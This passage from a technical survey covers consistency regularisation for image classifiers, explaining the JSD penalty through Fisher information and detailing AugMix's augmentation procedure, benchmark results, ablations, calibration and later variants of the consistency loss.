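Take a clean image $x$ and a slightly altered copy $x + \delta$. The probability of class $k$ changes by about $\nabla p_k(x)^\top\delta$, where the gradient $\nabla p_k$ lists how strongly each pixel value affects that probability. When the predictions nearly agree, the JSD is half the sum, over the classes, of the variance between the views divided by the mean probability. The variance of two numbers is a quarter of their squared difference, so

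$$JSD \approx \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{(\nabla p_k^\top \delta)^2}{p_k} = \frac{1}{8}\,\delta^\top G(x)\,\delta, \qquad G(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,\nabla\ln p_k\,(\nabla\ln p_k)^\top.$$

Statisticians call $G$ the Fisher information matrix. Here it measures how much the prediction changes when the image moves in a given direction. Averaging over the random augmentations gives

$$\mathbb{E}[JSD] \approx \tfrac{1}{8}\operatorname{tr}\big(G(x)\,C(x)\big), \qquad C(x) = \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top].$$

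The matrix $C$ describes the directions in which the augmentations move the image, and how far. The penalty therefore gives more weight to the network's sensitivity to changes in those directions.

For a two-class classifier with a single weight vector $w$ and logit $w^\top x$, for example, the approximate penalty is $p(1-p)(w^\top\delta)^2/8$, where $p$ is the probability of one class and $\delta$ is the shift that the augmentation applies to the image. Suppose the image has two features, both weights equal 2, and the augmentation shifts only the second feature, by 0.5 up or down. At $p = 0.7$ the penalty is about 0.026. Halving the second weight while $p$ stays the same cuts the penalty to a quarter of that. The first weight affects the penalty only through $p$.

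Gaussian noise moves an image equally in all directions, so $C$ is $\sigma^2$ times the identity matrix and the penalty is proportional to the trace of $G$. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis, 2021) analysed this case for the KL divergence between clean and noisy predictions, which to second order is four times the two-view JSD. The method draws the noise level at random between zero and $\sigma_{\max}$, which gives a penalty of about $\frac{\sigma_{\max}^2}{6}\operatorname{tr}(G)$.

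Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis then connect $G$ to the classification loss around the image. For a confident and correct prediction, a small trace of $G$ means that the loss has a gentle slope and little curvature, so a small perturbation can't raise it much. The curvature result relies on an identity between $G$ and the second derivatives of the loss, which is exact only where the logits are locally linear in the pixels. Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs, which pass positive inputs through and set negative ones to zero) are locally linear almost everywhere. The paper also bounds the probability of a large change under Gaussian noise, but the bound contains a factor of $2^d$ for $d$ pixel values. For a CIFAR image $d$ is 3,072, so the bound is informative only for extremely small noise or a nearly flat network.

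The same interpretation applies to other measures of disagreement. *There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data* (2018) shows that when small Gaussian noise is added to the image, the squared difference between predictions estimates the sum of the network's squared derivatives. With a natural change such as shifting the image, the penalty applies along the data manifold, the set of pixel patterns that real images occupy. *On Data-Augmentation and Consistency-Based Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) makes a similar connection to penalties on derivatives and stresses the importance of the choice of augmentation.

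AugMix's augmentations are often large, so the second-order formula is only a guide to what the JSD does in its training. *NoisyMix* includes a theorem that treats the augmentations exactly and assumes small values only for its own additional perturbations. NoisyMix trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion, and adds noise to the images and to the network's inner layers. Its consistency term is the JSD between the prediction for such a noisy blend and the prediction for the same blend of augmented copies. Erichson and colleagues prove that

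$$L^{\text{NoisyMix}} \ge \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le r_i} \ell(x_i + \delta_i, y_i) + \lambda\tilde{L}^{JSD} + \epsilon^2 L^{\text{reg}} + \epsilon^2\varphi(\epsilon).$$

The sum is the average classification loss when an attacker can change each of the $n$ training images by up to $r_i$. $\tilde{L}^{JSD}$ is the average JSD between clean and augmented predictions, slightly scaled down, and $L^{\text{reg}}$ contains penalties on the network's derivatives. The small number $\epsilon$ scales both the noise and the share of the second image in each blend, and $\varphi(\epsilon)$ goes to zero as $\epsilon$ does. Lowering the NoisyMix loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the total of the loss under attack, the disagreement and the derivative penalties.

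The assumptions are fairly strong:

- There are two classes, and blending happens only at the input.
- The network already classifies every training image correctly.
- Its output is locally linear at each training image and equals the gradient multiplied by the image, which Erichson and colleagues say holds for linear models and for ReLU networks with max-pooling.
- The clean training images average to zero, as do the augmented ones, and no image vector is too short.

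The radius $r_i$ is proportional to $\epsilon$, so the guarantee covers only small attacks. The guarantee also comes from the labelled blends rather than the JSD, so the theorem doesn't show that a consistency term alone protects against attacks.

In Erichson and colleagues' formula, once the predictions nearly agree, additive noise inside the consistency term contributes a weighted sum of squared differences between the network's sensitivity at the clean image and at the augmented one. Both views receive the same noise, so equal sensitivities add no penalty, however high they are. Erichson and colleagues conclude that this noise further smooths the network, but their formula supports only the narrower conclusion that it penalises differences in sensitivity between the two views. The labelled loss on noisy images and the ordinary JSD between clean and augmented predictions push sensitivity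 down directly.

### Consistency compared with labelled augmentation

Training on augmented images with their labels also makes the predictions for copies of the same image more alike, because the model has to predict the same class for each one. In *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*, Botev, Bauer and De (2022) measured how much an explicit penalty adds. They used several randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image in the same training step and averaged the losses, the class probabilities or the logits across copies. Averaging the losses requires the model to predict the label for each copy, while averaging the probabilities or logits requires only that the combined prediction be right, so the predictions for individual copies can disagree. The researchers then repeated the experiments with a symmetrised KL penalty between the predictions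 for individual copies.

| Clean accuracy | One copy | Averaged losses | Averaged probabilities | Averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 16 copies, no penalty | 74.1% | 75.0% | 72.5% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 16 copies, KL penalty | – | 75.9% | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet, 8 copies, no penalty | 78.2% | 79.3% | 76.6% | 69.6% |
| ImageNet, 8 copies, KL penalty | – | 80.1% | 80.4% | 80.4% |

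Without the penalty, averaging the losses gave the best accuracy and the most similar predictions of the three methods. With the penalty, all three were nearly equal. This is good evidence that agreement between individual predictions matters, although the ImageNet results come from single runs. Adding the penalty to ordinary labelled augmentation gained less than one percentage point.

A weight of 1 was close to the best in these experiments, and very large weights reduced accuracy. AugMix's weight of 12 is closer to 1 than it seems, because when three predictions nearly agree, their JSD is about a third of the average KL divergence between pairs. A weight of 12 on the JSD therefore corresponds to a weight of about 4 on the average KL divergence.

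Yang and colleagues explain with a linear regression why a penalty should add anything to labelled copies. There are $N$ examples with $d$ features each, and the labels carry random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Augmentation changes the features in $d_{\text{aug}}$ independent directions, none of which affects the true answer. The excess risk is the average squared difference between the learned function and the true one on the clean and augmented examples. If the regression must give identical predictions for each example and its copies, the expected excess risk is

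$$\frac{(d - d_{\text{aug}})\,\sigma^2}{N}.$$

If it instead trains on the copies with their labels, the expected excess risk is

$$\frac{(d - d_{\text{aug}} + d')\,\sigma^2}{N}, \qquad 0 \le d' \le d_{\text{aug}}.$$

Every coefficient that the regression estimates from noisy labels adds $\sigma^2/N$ to the risk. Exact consistency removes the $d_{\text{aug}}$ irrelevant directions, while training on labelled copies only reduces the regression's use of them. The quantity $d'$ measures how much of their added risk remains in that case.

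Yang and colleagues simulated this with 30 features, 50 examples and a noise variance of 1. Only five of the features influenced the answer. The augmentation left some features alone, doubled others and reversed the sign of the rest. The excess risk with consistency was $5/50 = 0.10$ when the augmentation changed 25 features and 0.20 when it changed 20. The simulated risks matched the theorem.

$d'$ depends strongly on the kind of augmentation. If the augmentation only reverses signs, each irrelevant feature appears with both signs under the same label. The regression then sets that feature's coefficient to zero even without a penalty, so $d' = 0$ and the two methods are equally good. If the augmentation instead doubles all 25 features, each copy still supports much the same spurious coefficient as its original. By the formula, $d'$ is then about 22 and the excess risk about 0.54, more than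 five times the risk with consistency.

*Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) studies a regression in which one feature correlates with the target in training but not in testing, as the background of a photograph might. Augmentation perturbs this feature. Here too, penalising differences in loss between clean and augmented copies mostly worked better than labelled augmentation alone.

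For more realistic models, the theory of Yang and colleagues gives upper bounds on the risk rather than exact values. For a two-layer ReLU network with one augmented copy per example and all but one direction perturbed, their bound scales as $\sqrt{1/N}$ with consistency and $\sqrt{d/N}$ with labelled augmentation. For deep classifiers, the number of labelled images needed grows roughly as $K \log K$ for $K$ classes and does not depend on network size. A second term in that bound is proportional to the probability that some augmentation of an image changes its predicted class, which is the worst-case version of the label-change probability above. The theorem guarantees that this term is small only when there are many unlabelled images on which predictions are consistent and remain consistent under small changes to the network's weights.

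Yang and colleagues also compared the two methods on CIFAR-100, with the same network and training settings for both. They kept 10,000 labelled images, 100 per class, and made seven copies of each with RandAugment, a method that applies randomly chosen image operations. The consistency loss penalised the Euclidean distance between predictions, not the JSD. Averaged over five runs, labelled augmentation reached a clean accuracy of 69.40%. The consistency loss gave:

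| Consistency weight | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 62.82% | 68.63% | 70.56% | 70.52% | 68.65% |

When the consistency loss has a weight of zero, the network ignores the augmented copies. Training on those copies with their labels added 6.6 points to that baseline, and using them in the consistency loss instead added 7.7 points at the best weight. So most of the gain came from using augmented images at all, and 1.1 points came from comparing predictions instead of training on labels. At weights of 1 and 20, the consistency loss did worse than training on the labels.

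In further runs, Yang and colleagues kept the weight at 10 and varied either the number of copies or the number of transformations applied one after another to each copy:

| | Labelled augmentation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 copy | 67.92% | 70.06% |
| 3 copies | 69.04% | 70.77% |
| 7 copies | 69.25% | 70.74% |
| 15 copies | 69.30% | 70.31% |
| 1 transformation | 68.56% | 70.66% |
| 2 transformations | 69.32% | 70.65% |
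| 5 transformations | 69.97% | 70.01% |
| 10 transformations | 69.66% | 68.95% |

The advantage of consistency regularisation fell from 2.1 points with one augmented copy to 1.0 with fifteen. This agrees with the theory, which predicts that the penalty helps most when augmented examples are scarce. All these figures are clean accuracy, so they support the claim that consistency regularisation uses augmented images efficiently, but they do not show whether it improves robustness to corruptions.

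### When augmentation changes the true class

With ten transformations per copy, consistency regularisation performed worse than labelled augmentation. Yang and colleagues think so many transformations changed what some images showed, and the penalty then forced the network to make similar predictions for images that no longer belonged to the same class.

Their theory of such faulty augmentations is more favourable to consistency. Labelled augmentation gives the altered example its old label, which causes a bias that remains however many training examples there are. The consistency loss uses labels only for clean examples. With the best weight, its excess risk in linear regression goes to zero as the number of examples grows. The best weight is finite and depends on how badly the augmentation distorts the answer. In one simulation it was 3.2. The CIFAR-100 comparison kept the weight at 10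 as the augmentations grew stronger, so it does not contradict the theorem. A smaller weight might have preserved consistency's advantage.

Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, give a more general account of how strong augmentation should be. They study labelled augmentation and ask how far the error on new, unaltered data can exceed the error on the augmented training set. Their bound adds three quantities:

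- the KL divergence from the original data distribution to the augmented one
- how much information the trained model retains about the particular training examples
- how much it retains about the particular augmentations it happened to see

Bouyahia and colleagues link these three quantities to the strength of the augmentation through a "group diameter", the average distance that random augmentations move an input, measured on the input they move most. A small diameter keeps the augmented data close to the original but does little to stop the model memorising its training examples. A large one reduces memorisation but shifts the data further and makes the model depend more on which augmentations it saw. They calculate all three exactly for a simple case where the model estimates an average from examples with added Gaussian noise. As the noise grows, dependence on individual examples goes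 to zero while the shift in the data grows without limit. A moderate strength is therefore best, which fits the rise and fall in the labelled CIFAR-100 results between one and ten transformations.

The theorem does not compare labelled augmentation with a consistency term. Bouyahia and colleagues interpret low dependence on the particular augmentations as a sign of invariance, so a consistency term could plausibly tighten the bound, but this has not been proved. They also warn that rotation can turn a handwritten 6 into a 9, in which case the consistency penalty would wrongly train the network to give both digits the same label.

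*Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise* (2026) shows that augmentation can loosen a bound on how well models generalise when test conditions differ from training conditions, whether or not the labels are noisy. A looser bound is a weaker guarantee, but it doesn't by itself mean lower accuracy.

### Constant predictions and unfamiliar corruptions

Zhang and colleagues constructed an example in which a classifier with constant predictions, and so no consistency penalty, has a lower robust error than the ideal classifier. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into narrow strips that alternate between two classes, and allow perturbations as wide as a strip. The ideal classifier makes no errors on clean points, but an attacker can flip all its predictions, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time with or without an attack, so its robust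 error is 50%. The example is deliberately contrived, since the perturbations also move points into strips where the other class is correct.

The cross-entropy term in the AugMix loss penalises constant predictions. With $K$ equally common classes, the best constant prediction has a cross-entropy of $\ln K$, or 6.91 on ImageNet. A network with a clean cross-entropy of 1 and a consistency weight of 12 has a lower total loss than that if its average JSD is below 0.49, which allows a great deal of disagreement. On CIFAR-10, where $\ln K$ is 2.30, a network with a cross-entropy of 0.2 and the same weight needs an average JSD below 0.18. Early in training, the cross-entropy is still close to $\ln K$, so even with slight disagreement, constant predictions can have the lower total loss. This may be why Laine and Aila had to raise their consistency weight slowly.

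Corruptions that do not resemble the augmentations are a harder problem. The label bound uses the average JSD over the training augmentations, and nothing in the derivation limits the JSD under other kinds of change. The matrix $C$ shows the same gap for small perturbations. If the augmentations never move an image in some direction, the penalty does not depend on how much the network's output changes in that direction.

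In the two-feature example, a corruption that shifts the first feature by 0.5 still changes the logit by 1, no matter how much the penalty has reduced the second weight. The classifier may even increase the first weight to compensate for the lost information, which would make it more sensitive to this corruption. This may explain why Geirhos and colleagues found that robustness to one kind of noise did not carry over to another, although they trained with labels and no consistency term.

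A deep network uses the same weights to respond to many kinds of image change, so making its predictions less sensitive to one kind may also make them less sensitive to others. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis report that consistency training with Gaussian noise alone also improved robustness to some blur, weather and digital corruptions. The theory does not predict how far such benefits extend.

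## AugMix step by step

AugMix is meant to protect a network from unfamiliar corruptions, mainly by making the training images more varied. Each time an image is used in training, AugMix runs it through several short, random chains of simple operations, averages the results, and blends that average with the clean image. The consistency term compares the network's predictions for the clean image and two of these blends.

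### The operations

Hendrycks and colleagues took their operations from AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for the augmentations that work best on a given task. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, count nine of them. Five move pixels: rotation, horizontal and vertical shear (which slants the image), and horizontal and vertical translation. The other four, which adapted AugMix code on Hugging Face lists by name, change the colours:

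- autocontrast stretches the pixel values to cover the full range
- equalisation spreads the pixel values evenly over that range
- posterisation reduces the number of colour levels
- solarisation inverts every pixel brighter than a threshold

Hendrycks and colleagues left out the AutoAugment operations contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which covers part of the image) because these overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C. They also used no noise or blur. Some overlap remains, since autocontrast also changes an image's contrast.

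They also warn that a badly chosen operation can change an image's true class. In their example, swapping the colour histogram of a bird photograph makes the bird look like a different species.

The version of AugMix in PyTorch's image library enables all operations by default, not just those on the restricted list. MosaicML, a company that makes training software, also used the full set in its version and warns that this rules out a fair test on CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C. Both versions provide only the augmentation, so users who want the JSD term have to add it themselves.

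### Building an augmented view

The starting point is a training image after the usual random crop and flip, which also serves as the clean view. AugMix then builds an augmented view in four steps:

1. Make three chains, each with one, two or three randomly chosen operations. All three lengths are equally likely, and each operation gets a new random strength, such as a rotation of 2° or −15°.
2. Apply each chain separately to the clean image.
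3. Draw three random weights that sum to one, and take the weighted average of the three results, pixel by pixel.
4. Draw a random number $m$ between 0 and 1, and blend the average with the clean image.

If $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are the chains and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ their weights, the augmented view is

$$x_{\text{aug}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,c_i(x).$$

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of positive numbers that sum to one, and $m$ comes from a Beta distribution, its counterpart for a single number between 0 and 1. Hendrycks and colleagues set the parameter $\alpha$ of both distributions to 1, which makes all sets of weights equally likely and all values of $m$ equally likely. The three weights are usually far from equal, with the largest averaging 0.61 and the smallest 0.11. The clean image supplies half of the view on average, but less than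 10% in one view out of ten.

Nine operations allow $9 + 81 + 729 = 819$ different chains, not counting the random strengths and weights. One long chain would also give variety, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that many operations in a row quickly make an image unrealistic. Averaging several short chains and adding back some of the clean image limits this effect.

A row of four grey pixels shows how the blending works. Values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the clean row has an edge in the middle. The weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $m$ is 0.4. Black fills any gap left by shifting the image.

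| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chain 1: shift right | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Chain 2: solarise | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chain 3: shift left, then autocontrast | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Weighted average of the chains | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Augmented view | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

For the third pixel, the average of the chains is $0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.3 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 1.00 = 0.36$, and the blend is $0.4 \times 0.80 + 0.6 \times 0.36 = 0.54$. Solarisation alone erases the edge, and the average of the chains has no step between pixels 2 and 3. Blending with the clean image restores the step to 40% of its original height. The result looks like a softened copy of the original row, with the edge in the right place.

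### Three views and one label

AugMix repeats the procedure with new random draws to get a second augmented view. The network processes the clean image and both augmented views in the same training step. The loss is the cross-entropy for the clean image plus $\lambda$ times the JSD of all three predictions. With $\lambda = 12$, the loss in the earlier three-class example is $0.22 + 1.08 = 1.30$.

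Hendrycks and colleagues do not give a value for $\lambda$ in their paper. Wightman (2020) set it to 12 by default in an implementation of the loss based on their released ImageNet training code. This implementation also applies label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class a probability slightly below 100%. *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* keeps the three views, the three chains and the uniform $m$, but adjusts the overall strength of the operations during training.

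### Results in 2019

On the CIFAR benchmarks, Hendrycks and colleagues trained four types of network with the same AugMix settings. Standard training used only random crops and flips.

| Corruption error | CIFAR-10-C, standard | CIFAR-10-C, AugMix | CIFAR-100-C, standard | CIFAR-100-C, AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 30.8% | 15.0% | 56.4% | 42.7% |
| DenseNet | 30.7% | 12.7% | 59.3% | 39.6% |
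| Wide ResNet | 26.9% | 11.2% | 53.3% | 35.9% |
| ResNeXt | 27.5% | 10.9% | 53.4% | 34.9% |
| Mean | 29.0% | 12.5% | 55.6% | 38.3% |

The error fell by 57% on CIFAR-10-C and by 31% on CIFAR-100-C, although the paper's introduction gives slightly different averages and describes it as roughly halved on both benchmarks. AugMix did much better on both than the best earlier method in the comparison, which had a mean error of 23.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 52.5% on CIFAR-100-C. Its mean error on clean CIFAR-10 images was also slightly lower than with standard training, at 5.1% compared with 5.4%.

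Predictions also became more stable. On CIFAR-10-P, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-P, the mean flip probability fell from 4.3% to 1.6%. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, came close with 2.2%, but its error on clean images was 17.3%.

On ImageNet, AugMix lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. All 15 corruption types improved. The normalised error fell most on contrast, from 79 to 58, and on motion blur, from 84 to 66. It fell least on brightness, from 65 to 58. Autocontrast may have contributed to the large gain on contrast.

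The ImageNet-P flip rate fell from 57.2% to 37.4%, a relative drop of 35%, compared with 15% for the mCE. A method that penalises changes in prediction should have a larger effect on stability, although the augmentations also contribute to it. Patch Uniform, which adds noise to random regions of the training images, was more stable than AugMix on Gaussian noise, with a flip rate of 32% against 46%.

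Part of the ImageNet gain may come from longer training. Hendrycks and colleagues specify 180 passes through the training data for AugMix and AutoAugment, but not for the standard network. AutoAugment, without the overlapping operations, reached an mCE of 72.7. AugMix improves on that by 4.3 points, compared with 12.2 points over the standard network.

Some later papers give different ImageNet figures for AugMix because they use the network that Hendrycks and colleagues released with their code. Its mCE is 65.3, compared with 68.4 in the original paper. *PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) lists it beside a standard ResNet-50 with an mCE of 76.7, a gain of 11.4 points. Comparing the released network with the original paper's baseline of 80.6 would overstate the gain by about four points.

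Other groups have reproduced the improvement. Mintun and colleagues trained the same type of Wide ResNet ten times with each method and found that AugMix reduced CIFAR-10-C error from 27.0% to 11.1%, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.2 points. Over five runs, plain error on ImageNet-C fell from 58.1% to 49.2%. Modas and colleagues found that AugMix raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 74.0% to 88.6% on CIFAR-10-C and from 51.9% to 64.9% on CIFAR-100-C.

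Hendrycks and colleagues also tested robustness to regular wave patterns, which they added to the CIFAR-10 test images one frequency at a time. The standard Wide ResNet was robust to broad, slowly varying patterns, but its error exceeded 80% on very fine ones. Training with AugMix preserved the robustness to broad patterns and greatly improved robustness to medium and fine ones. None of AugMix's operations adds fine noise directly, so this is some evidence that robustness can extend beyond the changes used in training.

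### Calibration

Hendrycks and colleagues also measured whether the network's confidence, the probability it gives to its top class, matches its accuracy. A calibrated classifier is right on, for example, 70% of the images to which it assigns 70% confidence. Calibration matters wherever a person or another program decides how far to trust a prediction.

To measure it, they sorted the test predictions by confidence and divided them into bins of 100. In bin $i$, let $a_i$ be the share of correct predictions and $\bar{c}_i$ the average confidence. With $b$ bins of equal size, the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error is

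$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}(a_i - \bar{c}_i)^2}.$$

Suppose there are two bins of 100 predictions each. In the first, the average confidence is 90% and 80 predictions are correct. In the second, the average confidence is 60% and 58 are correct. The gaps are 10 and 2 percentage points, so the calibration error is $\sqrt{(0.10^2 + 0.02^2)/2} = 0.072$, or 7.2%.

These are the averages over the four CIFAR networks:

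| | Corruption error | Calibration error, clean images | Calibration error, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.0% | 5.7% | 23.0% |
| AutoAugment | 26.0% | 4.6% | 17.4% |
| CutMix | 30.3% | 4.2% | 19.6% |
| Mixup | 23.5% | 13.9% | 11.4% |
| Adversarial training | 27.2% | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| AugMix | 12.5% | 3.6% | 8.5% |

Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. Mixup and adversarial training roughly halved the calibration error on corrupted images but greatly increased it on clean ones. AugMix had the lowest calibration error on both.

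Higher accuracy could account for much of AugMix's improvement in calibration on corrupted images. If a network is overconfident and its average confidence stays the same, every extra correct answer narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. AugMix raised accuracy on corrupted images by 16.5 points and lowered calibration error by 14.5. The JSD can lower or raise the network's confidence, and Hendrycks and colleagues report no calibration results without it, so its contribution to the improvement is unknown.

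AugMix can be combined with an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks. On ImageNet-C, the calibration error of this combination stayed nearly level as the corruptions became more severe, even though it misclassified more images. But good calibration alone does not make a classifier useful, because one that guesses at random and gives every class the same probability is also well calibrated.

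### What the augmentations and the JSD each contribute

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with different combinations of AugMix's components to separate their effects. In the table, "random operations" means one randomly sampled chain per image, and "mixed operations" means the full procedure with three chains and the blend with the clean image.

| | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
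|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| Random operations, no JSD | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| Random operations with JSD | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Mixed operations, no JSD | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Mixed operations with JSD (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

Most of AugMix's improvement comes from the augmentations. On CIFAR-10-C, mixed augmentations without the JSD lowered the error by 13.8 points, and adding the JSD lowered it by another 1.9, so the augmentations accounted for 88% of the total reduction. On CIFAR-100-C, they accounted for 13.5 of 17.4 points, or 78%.

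With random operations, adding the JSD lowered the error by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10-C and 2.8 points on CIFAR-100-C. With mixed operations, the reductions were 1.9 and 3.9 points, respectively. These effects are probably real, because AugMix's CIFAR-10-C error had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points across the ten runs by Mintun and colleagues.

Combining mixing with the JSD worked better than using either alone. On CIFAR-10-C, their separate gains over random operations were 3.9 and 2.3 points, and their joint gain was 5.8, close to the sum of 6.2. On CIFAR-100-C, the separate gains were 3.8 and 2.8 points, and the joint gain was 7.7, more than the sum of 6.6.

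Moving from standard training to random operations gave the largest improvement, nearly ten points on both benchmarks. Random operations also did much better than AutoAugment's learned policies, which are tuned for accuracy. With those policies, minus the overlapping operations, the same network had errors of 23.9% and 49.6%. This fits the idea that variety keeps a network from memorising particular distortions, but fairly modest variety is enough. Mintun and colleagues trained on AugMix images without the JSD and restricted the network to a fixed set of random augmentations. About 1,000 were enough to match ordinary AugMix augmentation, which would produce five million different ones over the same training run.

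#### What changes when the JSD is removed

The rows without the JSD differ from the others in more than the penalty. Only the clean view has a label in the full AugMix loss, so setting $\lambda$ to zero would mean training on clean images alone, and the error would stay near 26.9%. The networks in these rows reached errors of 17.0% and 13.1%, so they must have trained on augmented images with labels.

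Disabling the JSD probably also reduces the number of views per image from three to one. In the notes to their released code, Hendrycks and colleagues describe an option that disables the JSD for "faster training at the cost of slightly lower performance", and the faster training suggests fewer views. *Puzzle Mix* (2020) also reports that the JSD term triples the number of network evaluations. In the experiments in *How to augment your ViTs?*, the network trains on one labelled augmented image without the JSD, and on a labelled clean image and two unlabelled augmented ones with it.

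Adding the JSD therefore probably makes three changes at once:

- the label moves from an augmented view to the clean one
- the number of views per image rises from one to three
- the loss penalises disagreement between the views

The gain of roughly 2 to 4 points comes from all these changes together. Botev and colleagues found that extra labelled copies can help even without a penalty. Moving the label could reduce the gain, because the augmented views are no longer trained directly against it. The penalty itself might therefore contribute less or more than the table suggests. The AugMix ablation does not include a run with three labelled views and no penalty, which would separate these effects better.

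#### The components on ImageNet

The ablation covers only the CIFAR benchmarks, and the proportions may differ on larger images. On ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues tested random operations without mixing or the JSD and got an mCE of 76.1, 4.5 points below standard training. AugMix lowered the mCE by another 7.7 points. Random operations therefore gave 37% of the total improvement on ImageNet, compared with 63% on CIFAR-10-C. The rest of the ImageNet gain comes from mixing, the JSD and possibly longer training, but these results do not show how much each contributed.

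MosaicML found that using the augmentation without the JSD raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean ImageNet images by about 0.5 points. Hendrycks and colleagues reported a gain of 1.5 points for the full method. This comparison is rough because the training setups and augmentation operations differed, so the extra point can't be confidently attributed to the JSD.

### Sensitivity to the settings

Hendrycks and colleagues varied the settings of AugMix on ImageNet-C and found no substantial change in the mCE. They started from three chains of one to three operations, three views, 90 passes through the data and $\alpha = 0.5$ instead of 1. The lower $\alpha$ makes values of $m$ near 0 and 1 more common, so more views are either almost clean or heavily altered. MosaicML found that the same chains with $\alpha = 1$ also worked well across different sizes of ResNet.

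The number of views mattered somewhat more. Comparing the clean image with two augmented views worked better than comparing it with one, but adding a third brought only a marginal gain. Two augmented views are therefore a sensible compromise, since the network must process each additional view.

Changing the number of views also changes the size of the penalty. When the predictions nearly agree, the JSD is about one quarter of the average pairwise KL divergence for two views, one third for three and three eighths for four. Going from three views to two therefore makes the penalty about 25% smaller if $\lambda$ and the average divergence stay the same. The weight on each pair's KL divergence rises from one ninth to one quarter, but there is only one pair instead of three. The best $\lambda$ may therefore depend on the number of views.

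## Variants of the consistency term

The AugMix loss measures disagreement with the JSD, lets gradients flow through all three views and applies the label only to the clean one. Later methods changed one or more of these choices, or compared the clean image with a different kind of view.

### The measure of disagreement

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*, argue for a simpler measure, the squared difference between the logits of an image and those of its augmented copy, summed over classes. Adversarial logit pairing penalises the same quantity.

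Their theory concerns the worst-case error $R_{\text{worst}}$, the share of new images that at least one transformation from a fixed set makes the network misclassify. Under several assumptions, with high probability,

$$R_{\text{worst}} \le \hat{R} + \sum_i \|p(x_i) - p(x_i')\|_1 + \phi.$$

Here $\hat{R}$ is the error on the original training images, and $x_i'$ is the transformed copy of image $x_i$ on which the network gives the correct class the lowest probability. The last term accounts for the difference between training images and new ones. The bound is too loose to be useful with a large training set, because it sums the differences over all images instead of averaging them.

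Wang and colleagues switched from the L1 distance between probabilities to the squared distance between logits because the absolute value has a corner at zero and gradients are hard to pass back through the softmax. To see how much the softmax matters, suppose there are two classes, and the clean view gives class 1 a probability of 0.7 while the augmented view gives it 0.3. The squared distance between logits then has a slope of −1.7 with respect to the augmented view's class 1 logit, and the squared distance between probabilities has a slope of −0.34. At probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the slopes are −9.2 and −0.04. The logit penalty therefore has its largest gradients on confident disagreements, whereas the probability penalty's gradients fade there, as the JSD's do. The logit penalty's large gradients help with difficult views but do harm when the augmentation has ruined the image.

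Wang and colleagues compared several measures on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. They used three sets of transformations: removing fine detail, rotating by up to 60°, and changing or inverting the contrast. The table gives worst-case accuracy, the share of images for which the network classifies every transformed version correctly.

| Penalty | Detail removal | Rotation | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (labelled augmentation) | 59.5% | 44.0% | 63.7% |
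| Squared difference of logits | 62.6% | 51.7% | 68.7% |
| Absolute difference of logits | 62.3% | 46.9% | 71.0% |
| Squared difference of probabilities | 62.0% | 51.4% | 68.6% |
| Absolute difference of probabilities | 63.2% | 47.8% | 69.0% |
| KL divergence | 58.7% | 58.5% | 11.4% |

All four distance penalties beat labelled augmentation, but none is best in every case. However, another table in the same paper lists 63.3% instead of 68.7% for squared logits on contrast, which would remove that penalty's gain there.

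The KL results look faulty. The 58.5% on rotation can't be right, because the network must also classify the unrotated image correctly, and its clean accuracy is only 42.4%. In one test on handwritten digits, the KL network scored 9.8% on both clean and altered images, as it would if it gave every digit the same label. The available consistency weights went as low as 0.0001, and a penalty that small should have left accuracy near the 99% that labelled augmentation reached. The cause is therefore more likely to be a fault in the implementation than the KL divergence itself.

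On ImageNet-C, adding the squared-logit penalty to labelled augmentation with a single transformation lowered the mCE only from 76.3 to 75.6. The paper also reports an mCE of 64.6 for training on the worst of several transformations, below AugMix's 68.4. But one table lists that result as training with the penalty and another lists it as training without it, so the result can't be used to judge whether the penalty helps.

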